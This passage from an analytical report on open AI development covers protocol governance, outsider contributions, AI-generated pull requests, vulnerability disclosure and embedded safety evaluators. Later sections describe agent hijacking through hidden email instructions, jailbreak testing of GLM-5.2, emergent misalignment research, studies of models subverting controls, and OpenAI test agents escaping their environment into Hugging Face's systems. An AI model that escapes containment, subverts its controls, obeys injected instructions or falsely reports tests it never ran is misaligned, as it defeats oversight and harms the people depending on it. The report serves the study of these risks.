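A fair test of the donation's effect would require data on how long each proposal, including failed ones, spent at each step, and a similar protocol that stayed with one company for comparison. The dates alone show only that the project became slower to issue incompatible versions and that most of the latest delay was deliberate.

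The new schedule should make waits easier to predict, though not always shorter. New versions will come out every six months after March 2027, and the maintainers stop reviewing proposals for a version two and a half months before its release. An author who misses the mid-January 2027 deadline will have to wait for the September version.

### How fast outsiders build

People can adapt a published model without its developer's approval. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released the weights of its R1 model without the training data or training software. According to Linåker and colleagues, Hugging Face and a laboratory at Ant Group then set out to reproduce R1's abilities and publish the missing components. The release prompted this work even though DeepSeek had shared no decision rights, but the other organisations had to spend effort rebuilding what it had withheld. This is consistent with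 Boudreau's evidence on handheld computers, where giving outsiders access sped up their development work far more than sharing control did.

Teams that start from published weights also skip the most expensive stage of the work. A developer at SCB 10X, the Thai company behind the Typhoon models, told Linåker and colleagues that adapting an existing model was cheaper and allowed more customisation. AI Singapore builds on Llama and Google's Gemma, and describes its own models as foundations that are "70% complete", which others can finish for their own needs. The interviews don't show how much time each team saved, but adapting a model avoids most of the computing needed to train one from scratch, which took 800,000 processor-hours for Teuken-7B.

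Counting derivative models, which are made by modifying another model's published weights, exaggerates how much innovation there has been. Many differ little from the original. Some are compressed copies that run on cheaper hardware, which helps more people use the existing model but doesn't improve it. Others are brief experiments that only their maker ever runs.

Only a small share of the models on Hugging Face are widely used. Linåker and colleagues put the number of models on the site at almost two million in 2025, and cite earlier research in which 1% of its models received 99% of downloads. If the same pattern held across two million models, about 20,000 of them would account for nearly all downloads. Users also move quickly from one new model to the next, so older totals, such as Meta's count of about 60,000 modified Llama models, are now mostly of historical interest.

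Most derivative models are trivial, but the ones that matter most are not. AI Singapore's SEA-LION models serve 13 languages and dialects of Southeast Asia, and the Indonesian company GoTo used SEA-LION to make an assistant that speaks Javanese. Cohere's non-profit arm built Aya 101, which covers about 100 languages, on a Google model, and volunteers later derived Maya from the Aya family. In both cases, someone adapted a model for people whom the original served badly, and a different group then built on the result. An organisation measuring follow-on work would learn more from counting cases like these than from counting uploads.

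Outsiders can still get stuck when they depend on something they cannot change alone. Supabase, a database company, runs its Model Context Protocol (MCP) service without storing sessions, so under the old protocol it could not easily ask users to confirm an action, such as a query that would delete data. Its head of product, Inian Parameshwaran, said in MCP's July announcement that the new version removed this obstacle. Supabase could have written its own extension to the protocol, but the extension would have been of little use until other companies' software supported it. A team adapting a model rarely has this problem, because its version can work even if nobody else adopts it.

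### When slower decisions are worth the cost

Leaving aside delays for safety, waiting is worthwhile when a bad decision would harm users more than the wait does. The number of products that depend on a standard isn't enough to show whether waiting is worthwhile, because with more products, more developers would suffer from a mistake but more are also waiting for the improvement.

Whether it is worth delaying a change to a shared standard so it can be tested depends on how many products would have to adapt to the change without needing it. Suppose a flawed change causes 10 days of rework for every product that uses the standard, and ten weeks of testing cuts the chance of a flaw from 30% to 10%. Testing then saves each product an expected 2 days (10 × 0.2). Suppose also that a product that needs the new feature loses the equivalent of 5 days' work by getting it ten weeks late. If every product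 needs the feature, the delay loses more time than testing saves, but if only one in five needs it, the average loss falls to 1 day and the delay is worthwhile.

By that reasoning, MCP's 68-day trial is less clearly justified than the protocol's popularity suggests, because the stateless design was among the features developers had requested most. The maintainers reduced the effect of the delay by publishing the finished text at the start of the trial. Developers who wanted the new design could start work in May, and the rest had until July, when the final version appeared.

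The case for caution is stronger when a decision is hard to reverse. A Model Context Protocol (2026) proposal for retiring old features quotes the project's principle that removing something from the specification is "nearly impossible". It also reports that large companies using the protocol called endless support for old versions "corrosive tech debt". The project now announces a feature's removal at least twelve months in advance. This slows the maintainers down, but it lets companies plan the work instead of rushing to do it when a new version appears.

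One early decision in MCP later created extra work for developers. In November 2025 the maintainers added Tasks, a way to handle long-running jobs, to the core specification as an experimental feature. Companies that used it in production soon found problems. The July 2026 version moved a redesigned Tasks into an optional extension, and developers who had built on the original had to rewrite their code, even though they had been warned that it was experimental.

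Extensions now have their own maintainers and can change without a new version of the whole protocol. Companies that don't use an extension don't have to rewrite anything when it changes, so the extension's maintainers can move fast. If an extension works well in practice, the core maintainers can consider adding it to the specification, where mistakes are harder to undo and the slower procedure is more useful.

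## How outsiders contribute to code, data and models

Outsiders can improve a software library or a protocol extension because code comes in pieces that one person can read, test and undo. The weights of a trained model don't divide up like that, so most outside work on AI goes into the software, data and tests around a model, or into separate models that nobody merges back into the original.

### From proposal to maintenance

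On GitHub, the main site for open-source code, an outsider who finds a bug usually opens an issue, a public report that others can discuss. Someone then fixes the bug in a copy of the project and submits a pull request, which asks the maintainers to adopt the change. GitHub shows the maintainers which lines changed, and automated tests of the change typically finish within minutes or hours. A maintainer reads the change, checks that it fits the project's design and often asks for revisions before merging it.

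After the merge the contributor can leave, but the maintainers have to keep the new code working in every later version. A correct patch can still create more work for them than it is worth if it adds a feature only its author needs. The National Library of Norway faced this problem when it worked with Hugging Face to convert some of the company's code for JAX, a rival to PyTorch. Linåker and colleagues report that the institution's own version had features specific to its datasets, which did not belong in the shared code. The rest of the conversion was useful to both.

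Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, cite earlier research in which casual contributors were 49% of contributors to popular GitHub projects but made only 1.7% of the commits. *Characterising Open Source Co-opetition in Company-Hosted Open Source Software Projects* (Osborne, Ye and colleagues, 2024) examined three big AI libraries, PyTorch, Google's TensorFlow and Hugging Face's Transformers, up to September 2022 and found that the company in charge made roughly 80% of the commits in each. Occasional contributors still matter more than their share of commits suggests, because they run into problems that the core team never meets in its own work, and because future maintainers usually start as occasional contributors.

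### Why weights can't be merged like code

Training adjusts a model's weights together, so a contributor who adds medical texts to the training data may also change how the model writes code or answers in Polish. The new weights file can differ from the old one in billions of numbers, and nobody can tell by reading them whether the model has improved.

A reviewer has to run the model on evaluations, and learns only about the abilities those evaluations measure. To judge a change to pre-training, someone must first train a model with it. Developers save money by trying ideas on small models, but the improvements may disappear at full size.

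Improvements that work separately can also fail when combined. Suppose a toy model has two weights, 2 and 3, and its output is their product, 6. The correct output is 12. One contributor doubles the first weight and another doubles the second, and each gets 12. With both changes, the output is 24. Averaging the two versions gives weights of 3 and 4.5 and an output of 13.5, which is closer but still wrong.

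Developers sometimes average the weights of models derived from the same parent. The result can combine the models' strengths, but not reliably, so it needs a full set of tests. By contrast, two patches to unrelated parts of a program usually work together, and a maintainer can remove one if they don't.

Someone who improves a published model therefore normally releases a derivative model, and the original developer has nothing to merge. Outsiders more often contribute knowledge. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo found fragments of text that repeatedly made language models fail, partly because the models had seen too little of them in training. An interviewee from Ai2 told Linåker and colleagues that the finding had led to work that improved the institute's own models. Outsiders can check an explanation like this much more easily when the developer has published the training data,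 as Ai2 does.

Marin, a newer open-model project, tries to apply open-source software practices to all of model development. Its developers work in public on GitHub from the first day, with pull requests and community review, instead of waiting to publish a finished model. Reviewers can then catch a flawed experiment before anyone pays to run it, which saves more money on a training run than on a software test. But whoever controls the processors still has to choose which proposals to run. Linåker and colleagues cite Marin as a pioneer but did not interview its developers, and they give no figures on how many outside proposals it has accepted.

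### Which work suits outsiders

Four properties explain much of the pattern Linåker and colleagues found in their interviews. The table applies them to the work that is hardest for outsiders to join and to some of the easiest.

| Property | Pre-training a model | Evaluating models |
|---|---|---|
| Access: who can take part | The core team and chosen partners | Almost anyone can write or run a test |
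| Expertise: what they must know | Specialised skills, often learned only on the job | Often learnable, and a native speaker can judge an answer |
| Modularity: whether the work divides | A change can affect the whole run | Each test stands on its own |
| Ownership: who controls the materials | Someone owns the data and the processors | Usually open, under community rules |

Software work can also be divided among many people, but the expertise it requires varies a lot. EleutherAI's interviewee said that outsiders rarely contributed to GPT-NeoX, its library for training models, because few people have the skills. Adding a benchmark to EleutherAI's testing library requires knowing the benchmark's subject more than how training works. At SpeakLeash, the Polish non-profit, an internal team does most of the training. SpeakLeash's interviewee did not believe that Poland had many more people with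 the necessary expertise.

Some of these barriers are choices. Companies often keep their training methods secret for competitive reasons, though they could publish them without any extra computing hardware. Other barriers would remain even if everyone wanted to collaborate. For instance, a team may have to redesign its experiments and reassign its computing time if a partner joins halfway through a training run.

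Before a model's release, outsiders take part mostly by invitation. Hugging Face gave an unfinished version of SmolLM to several start-ups, which tested it and gave feedback while the company could still add abilities in post-training. Participation widens after release because the work changes from one expensive training run on which everyone depends to many small jobs that people can do separately, such as adapting the model to a language, testing it or building an application.

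Conventional open-source software changes less over its life than AI models do, according to Linåker and colleagues. A library may take patches in much the same way before and after a major version. But an organisation that wants outside help with a model before release has to share early versions or split off work that doesn't need its processors.

### Aya and SpeakLeash

Outsiders can contribute data for a model if the organisation asks for it in small enough pieces. More than 3,000 people contributed to Aya, a multilingual project from Cohere's non-profit arm. An interviewee from the project said that speakers of neglected languages were especially keen to help because they had seen their languages left out of language models.

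The staff set the structure and deadlines, and contributors chose how much to do and whether to lead. Coordinating them took effort because the team often held the same meeting in four time zones, and the leads for individual languages preferred different messaging services, including WhatsApp.

SpeakLeash's community wrote tools for collecting data and people's preferences, and supplied more than 60,000 responses to surveys about toxic text. Respondents needed to understand Polish but didn't need a graphics processor or any knowledge of how models are trained. Each answer was separate, so one careless response could do little damage.

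These totals don't mean that thousands of people were working on either project at once. SpeakLeash had about 100 active members on its chat server and over 3,500 passive ones. Masakhane, a volunteer project for African languages, hired a community manager because the volunteers it had relied on to run the community moved on when their jobs or lives changed.

Interest in any one model is even briefer, because developers soon move on to the next release. Linåker and colleagues cite research finding that the people who engage with a model on Hugging Face mostly want documentation, support or access, and few work on the model itself.

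Downloads are just as uneven. In a widely quoted 2024 analysis, Osborne, Ding and Kirk found that 1% of models account for 99% of downloads. Hugging Face hosted about 350,000 models at the time and now hosts several times as many. In Hugging Face's 2026 report on open source, the top 200 models make up about half of all downloads. This is also extreme concentration, but the two figures measure different things, so we can't use them to tell whether the concentration has changed.

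An organisation that wants lasting value from outsiders should therefore direct them towards work that will still be useful after the next model release, such as a good Javanese test or a carefully checked Polish dataset.

### Contributor agreements and paths to authority

Some companies require contributors to sign a contributor licence agreement before their work can be merged. The agreement typically gives the company broad rights in the contribution, which may include the right to release it under different terms. Google required one for TensorFlow and Meta required one for PyTorch, according to Osborne and colleagues, but Hugging Face did not for Transformers. Other projects use a lighter statement called the Developer Certificate of Origin, in which contributors confirm they are entitled to submit the work.

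A company doesn't always need an agreement to change the terms. The Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone, including the owner, put later versions under other terms. Hugging Face moved another of its projects, text-generation-inference, from Apache 2.0 to a more restrictive licence without consulting contributors. One contributor told Osborne and colleagues that their company then stopped contributing to any of Hugging Face's open-source projects, and that a handful of firms forked the software. Contributors who worry about this have to consider who makes the decisions as well as what they are signing.

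Contributors also want to know where a project is going. One TensorFlow contributor understood the part they worked on but said that outsiders could not see the plan for the whole library because Google discussed proposals internally. Several interviewees found the maintainers of PyTorch and Transformers friendlier. Osborne and colleagues invited 350 people but interviewed only ten, so these examples show what can put contributors off but are weak evidence of how often it does.

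A more welcoming project doesn't necessarily get a larger share of its commits from outsiders. Hugging Face required no contributor agreement for Transformers and discussed proposals in public, yet in the study's ranking of companies it made 91% of the commits, a larger share than Google made to TensorFlow (85%) or Meta made to PyTorch (84%). Chip makers had a strong commercial reason to contribute to TensorFlow and PyTorch, and a company that needs its products to work with a library will accept paperwork and plans it can't see.

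Contributors who don't need anything from a project are easier to lose. *Motivation, Governance, and the Viability of Hybrid Forms in Open Source Software Development* (Shah, 2006) compared a community-run project with a company-controlled one. People contributed to the company's project mainly because they needed something from it. The community-run project had such contributors too, along with hobbyists who kept going because they enjoyed the work. Hobbyists are valuable because they will do maintenance that no particular user needs enough to do alone.

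*The Role of Participation Architecture in Growing Sponsored Open Source Communities* (West and O'Mahony, 2008) distinguishes transparency, which lets outsiders follow a project's work, from accessibility, which lets them influence it. Company sponsors offered transparency more readily than accessibility. The study is old, but the distinction fits current AI projects well. A public repository where only employees can ever merge changes is transparent but not very accessible. If a project publishes how people earn the right to review and merge changes, and outsiders sometimes do earn it, volunteers have a reason to stay after their own bug is fixed.

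### When writing became cheap and reviewing did not

Writing a plausible patch used to take some time and some knowledge of the project, which limited how many were submitted. AI tools have removed most of that effort. Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable*, point out that the effort needed to produce a contribution has fallen faster than the effort needed to establish that it is correct, safe and maintainable.

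If reviewing a pull request takes 30 minutes and half of them are worth merging, maintainers spend an hour on review for each patch they accept. If only one in twenty is worth merging, they spend ten hours, and would often do better to write the patch themselves.

Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, looked for this effect in 294 popular repositories. They used activity in 2023 and 2024 to project what 2025 would have looked like without it. Pull requests were 6.8% above the projection, or about 520 extra a week, but only about 25 of those came from one-time contributors. The share of one-time contributors' pull requests that maintainers merged was about nine percentage points below the projection, a relative fall of 18%.

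Afroz and colleagues could not observe who had used AI, and they had no comparison group, so other changes in 2025 may have contributed. The fall in merges could mean that one-time contributors submitted worse work or that maintainers became warier of people they didn't know.

Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, searched 10,000 popular repositories for pull requests that maintainers had marked as "AI slop", the common term for low-quality AI-generated work. They found 1,786 by the end of July 2026. The monthly number rose from 62 in January to 342 in May, then stayed at about that level. Maintainers merged only 11 of the 1,786, and half of the rejected ones were closed within about six hours.

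The marked pull requests came from just 76 repositories, and a quarter of them, 454, were in Hugging Face's Transformers. Raskin and colleagues treat the total as a lower bound because many projects reject such work without labelling it. In 117 cases the maintainer said only that the work looked AI-generated, so inexperienced people may have written some of it themselves. Only 14% of the contributors had disclosed at the start that they used AI.

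Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 people with experience of code review, and 78% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. Reviewers don't seem to object to AI itself. Those surveyed were willing to review AI-written work if its author explained it, kept it to a sensible size, tested it and would take responsibility for it later.

AI review has not yet reduced maintainers' workload either. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) compares maintainers of projects that had adopted GitHub's AI reviewer with maintainers of projects that had not yet adopted it. After adoption, maintainers handled about 10% more pull requests and 14% more comments on each. People also submitted many more pull requests in the first month. Quick automatic responses may encourage submissions that a human still has to judge.

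### Protecting reviewers without losing newcomers

Most projects with a written policy on AI allow it under conditions. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, analysed 281 such policies, mostly from the 2,000 most popular GitHub repositories. Of these policies, 83% permitted or encouraged AI in code contributions and 15% forbade it. Two-thirds required substantial human involvement, such as understanding and testing the code, and about half required contributors to disclose their use of AI.

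Disclosure rules rely on the honesty of the people they are meant to catch, so many projects also limit who can submit. Ghostty, a terminal program, accepts pull requests only by invitation, according to Heise's *GitHub introduces measures against AI slop*. In February 2026, GitHub began letting any project turn off pull requests or restrict them to people who already have permission to change its code, according to its *New repository settings for configuring pull request access* (2026). In June, it let projects limit how many open pull requests each person without that permission can have. It then let projects restrict new issues as well, according to Visual Studio Magazine's *GitHub Extends Contribution Controls from PRs to Issues* (2026).

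These controls save time immediately, but they can shut out people the project would want. Digital Today's *GitHub limits pull requests to curb low quality code in AI era* reports that critics said the February settings in effect blocked outside contributions and made it harder for new participants to join. Filters can also catch genuine beginners, who often have new accounts. An automatic check in Transformers, for example, flags accounts that are new or that have copied unusually many projects in a day.

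Maintainers have good reasons to prefer defences that take little work. In a survey of 229 practitioners by Afroz and colleagues, 73% said they were likely to adopt stricter automated tests, and 71% were likely to close submissions with obvious warning signs without a review. Only 34% were likely to have more people help sort submissions, which takes volunteers that many projects don't have. Afroz and colleagues fear that projects will protect their current reviewers in ways that stop new ones from emerging.

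That fear is plausible, but none of these studies counts the capable newcomers whom a project has turned away. If casual contributors make under 2% of commits, a project can also exclude all of them and look healthy for years, until its maintainers leave and nobody has learned to replace them. Older research that Rahman and colleagues cite gives some idea of the risk, since about 30% of the people surveyed after a rejected pull request said the experience had discouraged them. Maintainers gave no reason for about a quarter of the rejections and labels that Raskin and colleagues studied.

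A limit on open pull requests per contributor seems a better first response than a ban on outsiders. It stops one person from submitting fifty patches in a weekend but doesn't affect a beginner with one good patch. It won't stop a flood of patches from many different people, though, and the 454 submissions to Transformers came from 298 authors. A project in that position needs to make each submission less work to review.

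Gao and colleagues tested a file of project rules that lists the evidence contributors and their AI tools should prepare. With the resulting material, reviewers correctly identified a contribution's level of risk in 37 of 38 cases, compared with 15 of 37 without it. The trial had 15 participants and tested whether they could find the relevant information, not whether the method improved the code that projects accepted. An AI tool can write a convincing account of tests that nobody ran, so maintainers would still need to run the important tests themselves.

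## What public scrutiny finds and what it takes to fix it

Openness guarantees only that anyone can inspect a project, though people often argue that this makes open projects safer. For inspection to protect anyone, someone competent must also look and report the flaw, a maintainer must fix it, and users must adopt the fix.

A hypothetical example shows how losses at each step compound. Suppose a competent person examines the faulty code half the time, reports the flaw 90% of the time and gets a fix 80% of the time, and 60% of users install the fix. A given user then has about a 22% chance of being protected (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6). Paying for an audit, so that someone competent always examines the code, would double that to about 43%, while perfect reporting would raise it only to 24%.

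### A software bug and a dangerous model behaviour

Suppose a researcher finds that a malformed file can make a software library run an attacker's code. She reports it privately to the maintainers, who reproduce the problem, fix the code, add a test and publish a new version. Some users are slow to install it, but nearly all would want it because the bug puts them at risk.

Now suppose she finds that an open-weight model writes working malware if the request looks like a routine security test. The developer has to train the model further, because there are no faulty lines of code to correct, and then check whether a reworded request still works and whether the model now refuses harmless questions. If all goes well, the developer publishes new weights, but it can't recall the old ones, and anyone who wants malware has a reason to keep them.

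Some model flaws are easier to fix. In agent hijacking, for example, a model that reads email for its user might obey instructions that an attacker has hidden in a message. The user is the victim, so they will want the corrected model. Releasing new weights is therefore a reasonable remedy for flaws that hurt a model's own users, but a poor one for flaws that help them hurt others.

### What outsiders can test with each kind of access

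| Access | What outsiders can test | What they can't |
|---|---|---|
| Service only | Answers, refusals, resistance to manipulative prompts, and the provider's filters | The model's internal activity, or whether the provider has changed it since the last test |
| Weights | A fixed copy of the model, its internal activity, and its behaviour after retraining or without its refusals | The provider's filters and monitoring, or where a behaviour came from |
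| Weights, training data and code | Whether test questions were in the training data, and which data caused a behaviour | How the developer uses its unreleased models |

An outsider who has the data and code can remove some of the data, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour disappears. Few outsiders can afford to do this with a large model.

Outside researchers need a model's weights to study what happens inside it, as work in 2025 on a fault called emergent misalignment shows. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan et al., 2025) trained models to write insecure code without warning the user, and the models then began giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. The researchers could do this to OpenAI's GPT-4o because OpenAI sold a retraining service, but the service did not let them see inside the model. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo et al., 2025)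 produced the same fault in small open-weight models. Much of the same team then found a pattern of internal activity whose removal largely suppressed the bad behaviour. OpenAI's researchers, who already had GPT-4o's weights, did comparable work on that model.

Examples like this prove that some safety research needs weights, but not how much of it does. A related problem is whether testers need the developer's permission. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, includes a list of past assessments. It lists the tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models as partnerships, but marks three entries for the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek and Qwen "no company involvement". Some of the DeepSeek and Qwen tests might have been possible through a paid service, but a tester with a downloaded copy can't lose it because the results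 are unwelcome.

### The US government's assessment of GLM-5.2

The Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's standards institute, finished testing the model on 8 July and published its findings on 17 July (CAISI, 2026).

For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the model's weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers instead of using Z.ai's service. It chose a compressed version of the model because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its customers, and it checked its set-up by reproducing two of Z.ai's published scores. The table compares some of the results, in per cent, with those of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

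| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: building attacks on known browser flaws | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive: hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench: translating programs between languages | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: fixing reported software problems | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| GPQA Diamond: graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

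GLM-5.2 came close to the closed models on the public science and software tests but fell far behind on PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. The public questions may have leaked into GLM-5.2's training data, or PortBench may be better at separating strong models from weaker ones. Reviewers can't determine which from the weights alone, but they might be able to if they could inspect the training data.

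The results on safeguards were mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even with the best of 30 public jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round refusals). But it never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, which ask for a working attack without stating a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the US models did. It resisted agent hijacking well. None of the public attacks succeeded, and attacks that CAISI tailored to the model took more attempts than with other open-weight models.

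None of these tests needed the weights, since in each one CAISI gave the model text and scored what it did, which it could have done through Z.ai's service. Having the weights still improved the test conditions, because CAISI needed no permission, Z.ai could not watch or change the model during testing, and the results apply to a copy without Z.ai's filters, which is what anyone running the model privately gets. By contrast, to measure the full abilities of the US models, CAISI had to use versions with their outer safeguards switched off, which the public cannot get.

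CAISI did not test any model with its refusals removed, an experiment that would have required the weights. It calls its safeguard results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2. An organisation deciding whether to publish weights would want the result of that experiment.

Public weights did let others check the work. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran its own tests and agreed with CAISI that GLM-5.2 was the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks at the time, and about level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks. Two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, rated it higher, on par with leading US models at investigating security problems and discovering flaws, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). CAISI had tested different skills, attack-building and hacking puzzles, so both verdicts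 could be right. Readers can see the disagreement and run further tests, which is harder when only one invited evaluator has access.

None of this repaired GLM-5.2. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that in August Z.ai held back the weights of the model's successor, GLM-5.3, for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. The delay may have made GLM-5.3 safer, but it came too late to fix GLM-5.2.

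### Do many readers make flaws easy to find?

The programmer Eric Raymond made the best-known optimistic claim about public scrutiny in the late 1990s: "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". The xz backdoor of 2024 is a good test of that claim because xz, a compression tool, was open source and present on most Linux systems.

For years xz had one unpaid maintainer, Lasse Collin. From 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan sent useful patches, while other accounts, probably fake, pressed Collin to share the work. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and in February 2024 released a version with a backdoor that could let an attacker run commands on other people's machines through their remote-login software. The malicious code was in the public repository, disguised as test files, but the script that activated it was only in the packaged release, where reviewers were less likely to look.

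Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor about five weeks later while investigating why remote logins were taking half a second too long. It had reached test versions of several Linux distributions but very few production systems.

Once Freund was suspicious, open code helped a lot because he could trace the delay to its cause and publish the evidence. But he was not auditing xz, and the many companies that relied on it hadn't noticed anything. If the backdoor had run faster, it might have spread much further. Raymond's claim is only about people who read the code, and hardly any of xz's huge number of users did. The attacker also gained authority in the way contributors to open projects usually do, by doing good work, in this case for a tired maintainer.

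### When AI does the reading

AI systems have made competent code review much easier to get. Early in 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them as high-severity. In April, Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an open-source operating system. OpenBSD's developers are known for checking their code carefully, so this is fairly strong evidence that skilled human reviewers can miss flaws in public code for a very long time.

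Fixing flaws has not become easier as quickly as finding them has. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, maintainers had not yet patched more than 99% of the vulnerabilities it had found. That figure dates from soon after many of the discoveries, so the backlog may have shrunk since. But somebody has to confirm each report and write a fix that breaks nothing else, and this work often falls to the same few people who already lack time to review patches.

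AI companies that find flaws in other people's code therefore have to decide how to disclose them. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* covers flaws that its staff or its AI tools find in open-source and commercial software. According to Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, OpenAI has since set out a five-stage plan for handling AI-found flaws, based on the case of the programming language PHP, in which maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first. However, OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* allows the company to tell government bodies or the public without a maintainer's consent in some circumstances. The policy sets no strict publication deadline, which gives overworked maintainers more time but can leave users exposed to a flaw for longer without knowing it.

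Attackers can run the same kind of search, and they also benefit from the repair. A published patch shows which lines were wrong, so anyone can use it to attack people who have not installed it. ExploitBench measures this skill by giving a model a vulnerable version of V8, an engine in Google's Chrome browser, together with the patch that fixes the flaw. The model must then build the most powerful attack it can.

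Finding a flaw is still a different job from exploiting it. In several hundred attempts, Opus 4.6 turned its Firefox discoveries into working attacks in only two cases, and the test environment had some of the browser's defences removed. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that in July 2026 the US and UK institutes found that Kimi K3, an open-weight model, achieved the most serious kind of attack on none of ExploitBench's 41 tasks. The best closed models averaged 20 with their safeguards off. Defenders with early access to the strongest models thus have a head start, but it helps only if they can get fixes written and installed before attackers catch up.

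Cal.com, which makes scheduling software, closed the source code of its main product in April 2026, arguing that AI had made public code too easy to attack. It kept a separate version open for hobbyists.

Closing the code makes an attacker's work harder, but it also shuts out the volunteers and researchers who would have reported flaws, and it cannot withdraw the versions people already have. Attackers can still probe a running service or analyse the compiled program with AI. Closing might suit a company that runs the software itself, can afford to search its own code and can update every customer at once. For a library that thousands of other organisations install, closing the code would remove most of the defenders, and the money would be better spent on people to fix the flaws that AI tools find.

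### Selected outsiders inside closed companies

A company that doesn't release its model weights can still give selected outsiders access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. Anthropic chose METR and is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require redactions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the six METR employees have company equipment and work in Anthropic's offices.

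In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as outside assessors. The terms vary even within one company, as the two OpenAI columns in the table show.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | Anyone with public weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves individual staff | Nobody |
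| What they see | Internal tools and extensive non-public data | Agreed parts of training, testing and internal use | Some internal tests and a few models, at least one of them unreleased | The released model |
| What they may publish | Their conclusions, with redactions | Two reports, with redactions, though not just because a finding is unfavourable | A report with redactions and nothing about unreleased models | Whatever the law allows |

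Reviewers with inside access can answer questions that they could not answer from a model's weights. METR spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate, though it would not have been surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3. It also publicly disagreed with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

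Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind those conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions freely and list the important evidence it had to leave out, so readers know where evidence is missing.

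Two weeks earlier, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had written *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under older terms, which let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic redacted nothing. The reviewers had seen only the company's internal risk report, so they presumably had fewer secrets to reveal. Deeper access seems to bring more redactions, even where the evaluator has a stronger right to publish.

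OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-like access in September, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its six-week pilot is not comparable. Transluce can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will report what it requested and what OpenAI refused. The full report, which the public won't see, goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, outside the company's management.

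Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger pilot, in which six people will investigate for four months whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the controls on them. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose that it declined, according to the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

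Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). In the principles it published in September, OpenAI also asks for time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, 2026). That is sensible for a flaw attackers could use, but less so for a finding about how the company behaves, where a delay mostly helps the company.

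Public weights would not replace this work. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's test agents escaped their environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. An open-weight developer that trains and uses models in private can have the same problem, and publishing the final weights won't reveal it.

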